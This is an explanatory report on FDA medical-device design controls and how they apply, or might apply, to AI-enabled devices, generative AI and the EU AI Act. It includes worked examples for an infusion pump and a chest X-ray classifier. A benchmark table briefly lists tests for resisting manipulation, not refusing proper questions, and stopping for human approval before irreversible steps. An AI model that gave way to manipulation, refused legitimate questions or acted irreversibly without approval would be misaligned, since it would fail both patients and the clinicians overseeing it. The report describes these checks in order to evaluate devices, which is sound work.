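# FDA design controls as a model for AI development

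## What design controls require of a medical device maker

Design controls are the procedures a medical device maker uses to plan, specify, check, review, change and record its design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required them for most devices since 1997. Until February 2026, the requirement was in section 820.30 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose ten lettered paragraphs filled about one printed page. The same duties now come from ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality management systems. These systems are the documented procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to make products that meet requirements. Design controls are also one possible model for rules on how companies develop artificial intelligence (AI).

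### Why the FDA took on design

The FDA's first quality rules for devices, in force from 1978, mainly covered manufacturing. A factory could comply fully and still mass-produce a badly designed device. The preamble to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) reports that the agency attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989 to errors designed into the device. The products ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers. A study of software-related device failures in fiscal years 1983 to 1991 traced over 90% of them to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production.

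Congress responded to the recall findings with the Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990, which gave the FDA authority over design work before production. The FDA took six more years to issue the rule. It published a proposal in 1993 and a working draft in 1995, and received some 450 sets of comments on the two. The rule took effect in June 1997. For the first year, investigators inspected design work and told firms what they found, but took no enforcement action over it.

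### The ten paragraphs, with one pump

*Design controls* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists the procedures a maker must have but leaves most of their content to the maker, because the same rules cover both surgeon's gloves and ventilators. The example below is an infusion pump, and its figures are made up. The pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. If the tube kinks or clots, the drug stops arriving, so the pump needs a blockage alarm.

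The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Paragraph (a) requires makers of all class II and class III devices to have procedures to control design. Infusion pumps, for example, are in class II. The requirement also covers a few class I devices, including any automated with software.

The maker then writes a plan, under (b), that covers the design activities, who is responsible for them, and what the different groups must provide to one another. In this example, the groups are the sensor engineers, the programmers, and the staff who hear complaints from hospitals. The maker updates and re-approves the plan as the work goes on.

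Paragraph (c) deals with design inputs, the written requirements that the design must meet. The user need might be that a nurse with several patients must learn quickly that a line is blocked. Nobody can test "quickly", so the team writes an input requiring the pump to sound an alarm within 60 seconds of line pressure reaching 400 millimetres of mercury, at 65 decibels or more one metre away. A designated person approves, signs and dates the input. The maker also needs a way to resolve requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous or in conflict. *Design Controls*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, gives an example in which someone has turned the need "portable" into a weight of 5 pounds plus or minus 1 kilogram, and someone else has to notice the mixed units and correct the tolerance to 1 pound.

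Design outputs, under (d), are what the design work produces, such as the sensor drawing, the alarm code, the speaker specification and the page in the manual. The maker has to state them so that a person can check them against the inputs, and has to include acceptance criteria. It also has to mark the outputs that are essential for the device to work, which include the pressure sensor but not the colour of the casing.

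At planned stages, the maker holds a design review (e), a formal, documented examination of the results. Each function involved in that stage sends a representative, and at least one participant must have no direct responsibility for the stage. Suppose the pump's independent reviewer is an engineer from the battery team, and nobody asks how the new alarm sounds next to the pump's other alarms.

Verification (f) confirms that the outputs meet the inputs. Technicians clamp the line on 30 pumps, and every pump sounds its alarm within 41 seconds, at 67 decibels or more. The design passes, and the team records the method, the date and who ran the test.

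Validation (g) confirms that the device meets the users' needs and its intended uses, under actual or simulated conditions of use. The final round must use early production units or a documented equivalent, not prototypes. The FDA reasoned that the people who build prototypes know more about the device than production staff and work under better-controlled conditions. The maker therefore takes pumps from the first production run into a mock ward, where 15 nurses each look after four patients while other machines beep. When a line blocks, six of the nurses leave it for more than three minutes because the blockage tone closely resembles the tone for a finished infusion, which can wait.

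So the pump meets all its written requirements and still fails, because the design input covered the alarm's delay and loudness but not whether a nurse could tell one alarm from another. More clamping would not have revealed that omission. Tartal describes verification as showing that "I made the product correctly" and validation as showing that "I made the correct product." Paragraph (g) also requires software validation and risk analysis "where appropriate". For the risk analysis, the maker lists hazards in normal use and in faults, including user errors, estimates each risk, and reduces the unacceptable ones without creating new hazards.

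Under (h), design transfer, the maker ensures that the design is carried over correctly into production. The calibration file on the production line must contain the approved pressure threshold in the approved units. Some of this work comes before the final validation because that validation requires production units.

The failed ward test leads to a design change under (i). The team proposes a distinct tone and a flashing message. It must identify, document, validate, review and approve the change before putting it into effect. It first amends the input to require that nurses can tell the blockage alarm from every other alarm. Then it repeats the clamp test, checks that the new tone does not drown out the old ones, and brings the nurses back for another ward test. This time all 15 respond. Some changes need only verification. In the FDA's examples, a chemical analysis is enough to verify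 the addition of chromium to a steel instrument, but a new sterilisation process for a catheter needs validation.

The last requirement is the design history file (j), the records that show the maker developed the design according to its plan and the regulation. The pump's file still includes the session that failed, along with both versions of the input, the reason for the change and the approvals. The FDA argued that such a history helps people investigate later faults and keeps a firm from repeating its errors.

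### Where the controls stop

The agency exempted research from the design controls, writing in the preamble that it did not intend them to cover concept development or feasibility studies. It advised makers to document their workflow so that an investigator can see where research ends and development begins. The maker therefore draws that line and has to be able to defend it. Tartal puts the start of design controls after proof of concept, when the firm plans to bring a device to market, and in any case before a clinical investigation of an unapproved device. Devices in such trials are exempt from most of the FDA's manufacturing rules but not from the design controls, because a maker who waited until the trials were over would apply the controls too late to benefit from them.

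Several firms feared that investigators without design training would second-guess their engineers. The FDA answered that the statute forbids it to use design controls to evaluate whether a device is safe or effective. Investigators instead judge the process, the methods and the procedures. An investigator who comes to believe that a device already on sale is dangerous must report it to the agency's device centre. Investigators still have to look at the content of the design inputs, because the agency also wrote that a maker whose inputs fail to address the intended use has broken the rule, however good the procedure that produced them.

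Most class I devices are exempt from design controls, but all those automated with software are covered, however simple, including those that contain AI. The FDA's reason was that verification, "or even validation", cannot assure the proper design of some devices, especially those with extensive software. Tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour, and if that sample is too limited, the assurance has to come partly from how people built the program.

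### Industry's objections

Manufacturers told the FDA that the controls would severely restrict creativity, and that requiring a plan with complete test criteria at the start ignores how designers work. The FDA had the stronger argument on planning, because the rule never demanded complete criteria in advance and its text provides for makers to revise the plan "as design and development evolves". The agency added that the more a firm defines early, the less it will have to change later. Manufacturers also complained that controlling every change would inhibit innovation. The FDA replied that the duty to document begins only once the maker has approved its initial inputs, and that the effort should match the significance of the change.

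The FDA also made concessions in the final text. It removed the requirement that design inputs "completely" address the intended use, since no one can foresee every event, and dropped a requirement to test units from the first three production runs. Small firms had read the draft as barring anyone involved in a design from reviewing it, which would have meant hiring outside engineers. The final text lets the designers take part alongside one colleague from another part of the project.

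The FDA had little more than a prediction about innovation as a whole. Its contractor, Eastern Research Group (ERG), conceded that the costs might affect some decisions to develop products with marginal or uncertain profits, but judged that the rate of innovation would not fall substantially.

### The forecast, and what came after

ERG also estimated the benefits of design controls. From the reports of deaths and injuries that the FDA received in 1991, it estimated that device failure caused 164 deaths. The database had no code for design faults, so ERG applied the share of recalls between 1988 and 1991 that the FDA attributed to inadequate design controls, which was 30%, and got 49 deaths. ERG then asked a panel of industrial engineers and regulatory specialists to judge whether design controls could have prevented each of 100 randomly sampled design-related recalls. The expected value of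 their answers was 73%, which implies 36 deaths avoided a year, or 43 after an allowance for under-reporting. As a check, the FDA linked design-related recalls to deaths reported for the same devices around the same time. It found about 60 deaths a year, and applying the 73% rate gives 44 avoided.

The agency compared those 36 to 44 lives, valued at $5 million each, with a yearly cost of $81.9 million for the whole regulation. Design controls accounted for $57.5 million of that cost, mostly for verification and validation. The benefit is well above the cost, even without counting the 484 to 677 serious injuries that ERG expected the rule to prevent each year. But the benefit is a forecast. The 73% is expert opinion, given in hindsight about designs already known to be faulty, and ERG assumed that firms would implement the controls in full.

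Evidence from after 1997 is thin. Tartal cites an FDA recall report for fiscal years 2003 to 2012 in which design and software were still among the most frequent causes of recalls, along with nonconforming materials. The problem therefore persisted, but the report doesn't show how large it would have been without the rule, in a decade when more devices came to contain software. FDA's *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality* (October 2011) found that complications had grown faster than the industry, which doubled in size between 2001 and 2009, according to Akre (2011) in *FDA: Medical Device Complications Growing Faster than Industry*. This finding is also inconclusive, because counts of complications rise when people report more of them, and because the study focused on quality assurance for marketed devices and not on work before marketing, as Newberger (2011) noted in *FDA Issues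 Report on Medical Device Quality*.

In the same year the agency launched a programme called Case for Quality, meant to move firms beyond baseline compliance, which is an imperfect proxy for safety. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory affairs professionals, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said that one manufacturer can meet the agency's requirements and still make a poor device, while another falls short of some of them and makes a good one. He wanted to keep the quality regulation but thought it was not enough. FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* makes a similar point about enforcement, which does not by itself lead firms to focus on improving their products. The agency also began sending fewer warning letters. FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* (2018) counts 32 to device companies in fiscal 2018, down from 213 in 2012,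 and links the drop to a more interactive approach to firms in violation.

Some evidence on infusion pumps points the other way. In an FDA report summarised by Yuma News Now, the agency credits increased compliance actions and voluntary recalls, for pumps and for defibrillators, with better devices and fewer reported injuries and deaths. But the agency is describing its own work, and the report doesn't separate design from everything else an inspection covers. None of these sources isolates the effect of design controls. The rule took effect across the whole industry on one date, leaving no comparison group. The case for it therefore still rests mostly on the recall studies of the 1980s, the panel's 73% figure, and the simple logic of the example of the nurses and the alarm.

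### The switch to ISO 13485

On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) replaced the 1996 text. Most of it consists of a reference to ISO 13485:2016, which device makers already had to follow in many other countries. Design is in clause 7.3 of the standard, and its subclauses match the old paragraphs by subject:

| Subject | 820.30 | ISO 13485 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | (a) | 7.3.1 |
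| Planning | (b) | 7.3.2 |
| Inputs | (c) | 7.3.3 |
| Outputs | (d) | 7.3.4 |
| Review | (e) | 7.3.5 |
| Verification | (f) | 7.3.6 |
| Validation | (g) | 7.3.7 |
| Transfer | (h) | 7.3.8 |
| Changes | (i) | 7.3.9 |
| History file | (j) | 7.3.10 |

When it published the rule, the FDA (2024) called the two sets of requirements "substantially similar", which is mostly true for design. Both cover the same classes of device. Makers still don't have to record every change proposed in the earliest stages, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) confirms that the design requirements still apply to devices under clinical investigation. The design history file has become the design and development file, with much the same contents.

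The QMSR weakened one safeguard by no longer explicitly requiring a design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The standard calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. The FDA still describes independent review as important, but lets the maker decide who takes part.

The old design rule mentioned risk analysis once, under validation. ISO 13485 builds risk management into the whole quality system, from purchasing to complaints. The FDA describes this as making an existing expectation explicit. But according to *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, serious deficiencies in risk management can now help put an inspection in the FDA's most severe category.

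Investigators may also ask for internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The FDA previously did not request these records, on the theory that firms would write less self-criticism if they expected the regulator to read it. Some manufacturers repeated that argument in their comments. The FDA replied that other countries' regulators already see such records and that its own investigators had long had access to the resulting corrective actions. This reply addresses the complaint that disclosure is burdensome better than the complaint that it discourages candour.

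The FDA's old inspection technique came with sampling tables. Under the new one, according to King & Spalding, investigators choose what to examine based on the firm's risks, across six areas that include change control as well as design and development. A first baseline inspection covers at least 22 elements of the regulation, and most later inspections can cover as few as one element per area. An ISO 13485 certificate does not replace an FDA inspection.

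The FDA expects the switch to save money, chiefly because firms that sell abroad no longer have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. The published rule contains two estimates of the annual net saving, both at a 7% discount rate: about $532 million in its summary and $507 million in its economic analysis. The costs fall on firms that had never worked to the international standard. The agency assumed these were very small domestic manufacturers, about 5,350 establishments, with total one-time costs of roughly $50 million.

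## How the FDA applies design controls to AI-enabled devices

The FDA has no separate design rule for AI. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The FDA does not regulate a language model that helps a student revise anatomy, but the same model is part of a device when it is built into a product sold to interpret patients' ECGs. The agency drew this distinction in a 2024 briefing for its digital health advisers. The device's manufacturer must apply the design controls, even if another company trained the model.

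That firm also needs permission to sell its device, which is a separate duty from following design controls. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The reviewer judges evidence about the product, normally without an inspection of the firm. An investigator who visits later looks at procedures and records. A maker can therefore hold a clearance while breaking the design rule, and good design controls do not by themselves give it the right to sell. Much of the paperwork serves both duties, because the verification and validation reports in the design file are also the main evidence in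 the submission.

### The January 2025 draft

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what the agency wants to see in that evidence. Guidance does not bind device makers, though few ignore it.

Much of the draft concerns data, which had no counterpart in the infusion pump. An engineer chose the pump's pressure threshold and could explain it, whereas training sets the millions of numerical weights in an image classifier. The training data therefore partly determines how the device behaves, as a specification does for other devices. The FDA asks makers to describe where their data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, how well it represents the intended patients, and how they kept test data separate from training data. It also asks for performance results with confidence intervals, overall and for subgroups of patients, and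 for evidence that users can understand the output.

The agency also encourages a plan for monitoring performance after launch. A classifier can get worse even if no one changes it, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners. In the notice reposted by Jama Software, a vendor of requirements software, the FDA sought comments on using such a plan to reduce risk and on whether its recommendations were adequate for generative AI. The agency wants records including a description of the model, the risk management file and a history of software versions. The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara told clients to expect to spend more time on design documentation.

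The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top guidance priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA and its foreign counterparts write common documents through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. In January 2025 the forum finalised ten principles of good machine learning practice, which include keeping training and test data independent, evaluating the clinician and the AI as a team, and monitoring models in use. In April 2026 it released a draft lifecycle framework. That draft is organised by the stages of a device's life, whereas the FDA's own draft is organised around the contents of a marketing submission. The forum's documents have no legal force until a national regulator adopts them.

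### A change plan for a chest X-ray classifier

Device makers normally need a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a pump, but a firm that wants to retrain a classifier twice a year would spend much of its time waiting for the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes when it authorises the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current advice is the August 2025 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

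A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a plan might cover a hypothetical classifier that flags adult chest X-rays showing a possible pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse a lung, so that a radiologist reads those images first.

The only change the description permits is retraining the same network, up to twice a year, on newly labelled adult X-rays, which may include images from makes of scanner absent from the original training data. Using the classifier on children, or to detect pneumonia, would change what the device is for and require a new submission.

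In the impact assessment, the company compares the device before and after the change and lists what could go wrong. New images will come mostly from outpatient clinics, where patients stand in front of a fixed machine. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and those images look different. Retraining could therefore improve the classifier's average performance while making it worse for the sickest patients, so the company adds a separate limit for portable images to the protocol.

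The protocol also covers how the company collects and labels data, how it retrains, and how it rolls out an update and tells users. The test set holds 1,200 images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show a pneumothorax, including 120 from portable machines. Sensitivity is the share of images with a pneumothorax that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of images without one that it does not flag. For overall sensitivity and specificity, the limit applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, to allow for chance in which images were selected.

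| Measure | Limit | Version on sale | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 400 cases | Lower bound at least 87% | 91.0% (lower bound 87.8%) | 94.0% (lower bound 91.2%) |
| Specificity, 800 other images | Lower bound at least 85% | 88.5% (lower bound 86.1%) | 89.0% (lower bound 86.6%) |
| Sensitivity, 120 portable cases | At least 88% | 89.2% | 85.0% |

The retrained version finds 376 of the 400 cases, 12 more than the version on sale. On portable images it finds 102, five fewer than the version on sale, and misses the limit, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company keeps the old version running, records the failure and traces it to the new training images, only 3% of which came from portable machines.

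The plan allows the company to add more portable images and retrain, but not to lower the 88% limit. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission, in which the company can argue to the FDA that the better average is worth the loss.

A second attempt also needs fresh test images. A version whose true sensitivity on portable images is 85% would reach 88% on a random set of 120 nearly one time in five, so a team that retrains and retests often enough will eventually pass by chance. If the team keeps reusing the same images, it will also start to tune the network to them, perhaps unintentionally.

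This is change control with the acceptance criteria agreed in advance. The quality system still applies to every update, and the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). But the FDA reviews the limits only once, and after that the company judges its own test results against them. Without the row for portable images, the worse version would have gone out to hospitals with a better overall score. The pump's designers made the same kind of mistake with their alarm tones.

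### Pull requests as design controls

A machine-learning team may change its code and data many times a week, too often for signed paper forms to keep up. *Continuous design control for machine learning in certified medical systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and Mikkonen, 2022) proposes using pull requests as the controls. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues review before anyone merges it. The software already records the discussion, test results, approvals and dates. For machine learning, the paper adds model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's purpose, data and performance, so that the repository also holds an audit trail for regulators.

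At the X-ray company, an engineer would open a pull request to retrain the network and link it to the requirement it serves and the clause of the plan that permits it. The request would contain the changed training code and an identifier for the exact dataset. An automated job would train the network, test it on the 1,200 images and attach a model card with the results. The result of 102 out of 120 would block the merge and stay on record, so an investigator could still see it two years later. A reviewer from another team would serve as the independent reviewer that the old paragraph (e) required.

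The method is appealing because engineers produce the evidence as they work instead of reconstructing it before an inspection. Stirbu and his co-authors demonstrated it on one industrial system and did not measure whether it led to safer devices. An approval recorded in a repository doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the work carefully. Some validation, such as watching radiologists use the output on a busy shift, happens outside the repository, so somebody has to add those results.

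### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, JAMA Health Forum) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6% of the total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation and among those from publicly traded companies, which made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

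The early timing of the recalls is at least consistent with faults that better validation would have caught before launch. It is weak evidence about design controls themselves, because nearly all these firms had to follow them. Outsiders can see whether a firm reported clinical validation, but the design history file is confidential, and a firm may have done validation that it never made public. Large listed companies probably sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, and both lead to more recalls. Some recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a scanner with one AI feature counts as an AI-enabled device.

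### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Unlike the X-ray classifier, which takes one kind of image and returns one kind of answer, a chatbot that advises patients takes any question and may give different answers to the same one. On 18 August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation on such products with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions. The FDA stated that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

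Few, if any, FDA-authorised devices use generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the clinical decisions.

The FDA proposes to rate each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, with levels for giving information, directing the user to do something, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. In the agency's examples, as relayed by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high, even though it only gives information. Adding "talk to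 your doctor" does not move an answer down. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, pointed out that device makers already rate risks by probability and severity of harm, and that the two axes work in much the same way. Covington's lawyers noted that the FDA has not linked the grid to its three device classes or specified how much evidence each region would need.

Before selling a device, its maker would first benchmark the finished device as configured for use, not just the foundation model. The FDA borrowed this idea from how medical trainees are examined, since no exam can cover every patient they might meet. The agency lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

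| Element | Example of what a test would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sends urgent cases for care, without sending everybody |
| Staying within scope | Resists manipulation, without refusing proper questions |
| Handling uncertainty | Defers to a clinician when evidence is contested |
| Clinical knowledge | Knows current guidelines and drug interactions |
| Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis |
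| Quantitative analysis | Adjusts a dose for weight and kidney function |
| Communication | Suits the patient's level of health literacy |
| Robustness | Gives consistent answers to reworded questions |
| Subgroup performance | Works across dialects, accents and demographic groups |
| Agentic skills | Stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Anyone grading the answers, and any language model used as a grader, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

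Clinical confirmation would follow, under real or realistic conditions. The options, from least to most rigorous, are to run the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside live care, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, and conduct a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

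Lenz observed that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also found that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary, even though pass marks should come from those inputs. This seems the most serious omission in the paper. The pump team could turn "quickly" into 60 seconds, but there is no agreed way to turn "gives safe advice" into a requirement that a tester can check. Ten benchmarks don't solve this, because somebody still has to decide what score is good enough and for which patients.

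### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising a device if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to these companies, favours the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device on one population, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics is right about what studies miss, but monitoring finds a fault only after the device has given patients bad advice, and only if someone notices. Lenz recalled that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices on paper but has been reluctant to make them in practice. She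 added that the QMSR requires new verification when a design changes, while a generative device's behaviour may drift without a discrete change to trigger that verification.

Design controls are harder to apply when a device runs on another company's foundation model, as many of these devices will. The design rules require the maker to approve a change before putting it into effect, but a supplier that hosts the model on its own servers can update it before the maker has approved the change. ISO 13485 already requires, where applicable, a written agreement that suppliers will give notice of significant changes. For generative AI, the FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker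 could rerun its original benchmarks after each update and compare the scores. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a fixed test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced update.

A predetermined change control plan may not help much here. The X-ray company could name one change and three limits in its plan, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) expresses doubt that makers can specify changes to models, prompts and retrieval systems that far ahead. A device maker also knows even less about a supplier's next model than about its own.

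Device makers also know little about the foundation model they currently use. The FDA therefore suggests that foundation model developers could send it a confidential file on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its guardrails, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective. The scheme would be voluntary, and a developer with a large market outside medicine would lose little by declining. The FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

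### The comments

The docket closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers wanted technology companies to be accountable for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

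The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers, raised different concerns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supported using the two axes to manage risk and decide what evidence is needed, but not as a new classification system. It warned that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead firms to design around the categories instead of the risks, and asked for objective criteria with worked examples. The FDA had suggested that patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer, but the Chamber opposed treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it.

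The Chamber disliked the word "competency" too, because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wanted tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This approach is closer to how design controls work, because a named task can become a design input. It is less useful for a device that accepts any question, because the maker cannot list all the tasks in advance.

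The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 also include draft guidance on generative AI. Covington's lawyers expect formal policy to take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and its main guidance documents years later.

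## Laws and proposals that carry the approach to other AI

People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually have drug approval in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before the next step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Design controls instead require a firm to follow a disciplined development process, and the investigator who checks them does not approve or reject the product.

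The FDA applies both design controls and premarket review to medical devices, which makes them easy to confuse, but a law on AI could contain either without the other. It could require a developer to write down requirements, test against them and record every change, but leave the release decision to the developer, or it could have an agency license a model on its test results without examining how the developer built it. To approve products, an agency has to know how much evidence is enough. It can inspect procedures with less knowledge, but a company with weak procedures may pass.

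### An internal audit with its own design history file

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google staff, is the proposal that borrows most directly from design controls. It describes an audit that a company's own employees would carry out before a product's launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper's example is an invented consultancy with two clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and another that wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

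During scoping, the product team hands over its requirements and the company's statement of ethical principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. The photo booth seems to risk little more than annoying customers. With the screening tool, a missed case could leave a child in danger, and a false alarm could break up a family.

During mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers and review the existing development records. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The booth now looks more likely to cause harm, because it would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

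In artifact collection, auditors check that the necessary documents exist. These include model cards and datasheets. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. The booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training images belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them afterwards or require the product team to do so. A medical device maker that did this would have trouble with an FDA investigator, because its records have to show approvals from the time of the work.

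During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The booth's developers might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The company might cancel the screening tool. The auditors then gather the documents into an "algorithmic design history file" and base their final report on it.

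Raji and her co-authors acknowledge that they took that file from the medical device industry. They also took from it the idea that scrutiny should depend on intended use, since the same algorithm might be used to identify cats or tumours. Their checklists came from aerospace, and much of their model for internal auditors came from finance.

A federal regulation sets the standard for a device maker's design history file, but in the algorithmic version that Raji and colleagues proposed, a company shows that its product fits the values the company itself has declared. The audit is voluntary, and no outsider has a right to inspect the file. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that audits can turn into reputation management. They also credited design controls and auditable processes in aerospace and medicine with having "dramatically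 improved safety", but for device design controls, that claim goes well beyond the available evidence.

Companies have since adopted parts of the audit. Model cards, which predate it, are now common, and large developers publish longer versions with their main releases. Little public evidence suggests that companies keep algorithmic design history files or run all five stages.

### Article 17 of the EU AI Act

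The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this discipline by law. Under Article 17, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, must have a documented quality management system covering thirteen items. One item is procedures for "design, design control and design verification". Device makers will recognize the phrase, but the requirement only loosely matches the old FDA rule.

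| Part of 820.30 | Closest item in Article 17 |
|---|---|
| Planning | Responsibilities of management and staff (m) |
| Inputs | Technical specifications and standards to apply (e) |
| Outputs | None by name |
| Review | None by name |
| Verification | Design verification (b) |
| Validation | Examination, test and validation before, during and after development (d) |
| Transfer | None by name |
| Changes | Managing modifications to the system (a) |
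| History file | Record-keeping (k) |

Article 17 does not explain what "design control" involves and, unlike the FDA's rule, does not require a reviewer from outside the stage under review. Other articles partly fill the gap in inputs by setting requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, which providers must make specific enough to test. Article 17 is much stronger on data, requiring procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and storing it, none of which the FDA's 1996 text mentioned. It also covers risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

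For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, then declares compliance. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body. The provider must keep the records for ten years, and national authorities can ask for them. Article 17 therefore requires disciplined development, but the provider usually decides whether the system can go on the market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that an open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system.

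No provider has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, as reported in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

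The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The draft standard for Article 17, prEN 18286, was open for public consultation until 27 December 2025. The European standards bodies adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. On 14 October the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Because of the listing, providers that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. It is the first standard published in support of the Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of several, alongside others on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

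The law firm CMS explained in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that "quality" in the draft meant legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not customer satisfaction. A medical device maker could add the new controls to its existing quality system instead of building a second one.

Article 17 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Their developers have had separate duties since August 2025, including writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties overlap with verification and record-keeping, but they do not require a design process. A firm that sells a hiring tool will need design control procedures, but the supplier of the tool's language model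 will not need them unless it also sells its own high-risk system.

### What American researchers would take from the FDA

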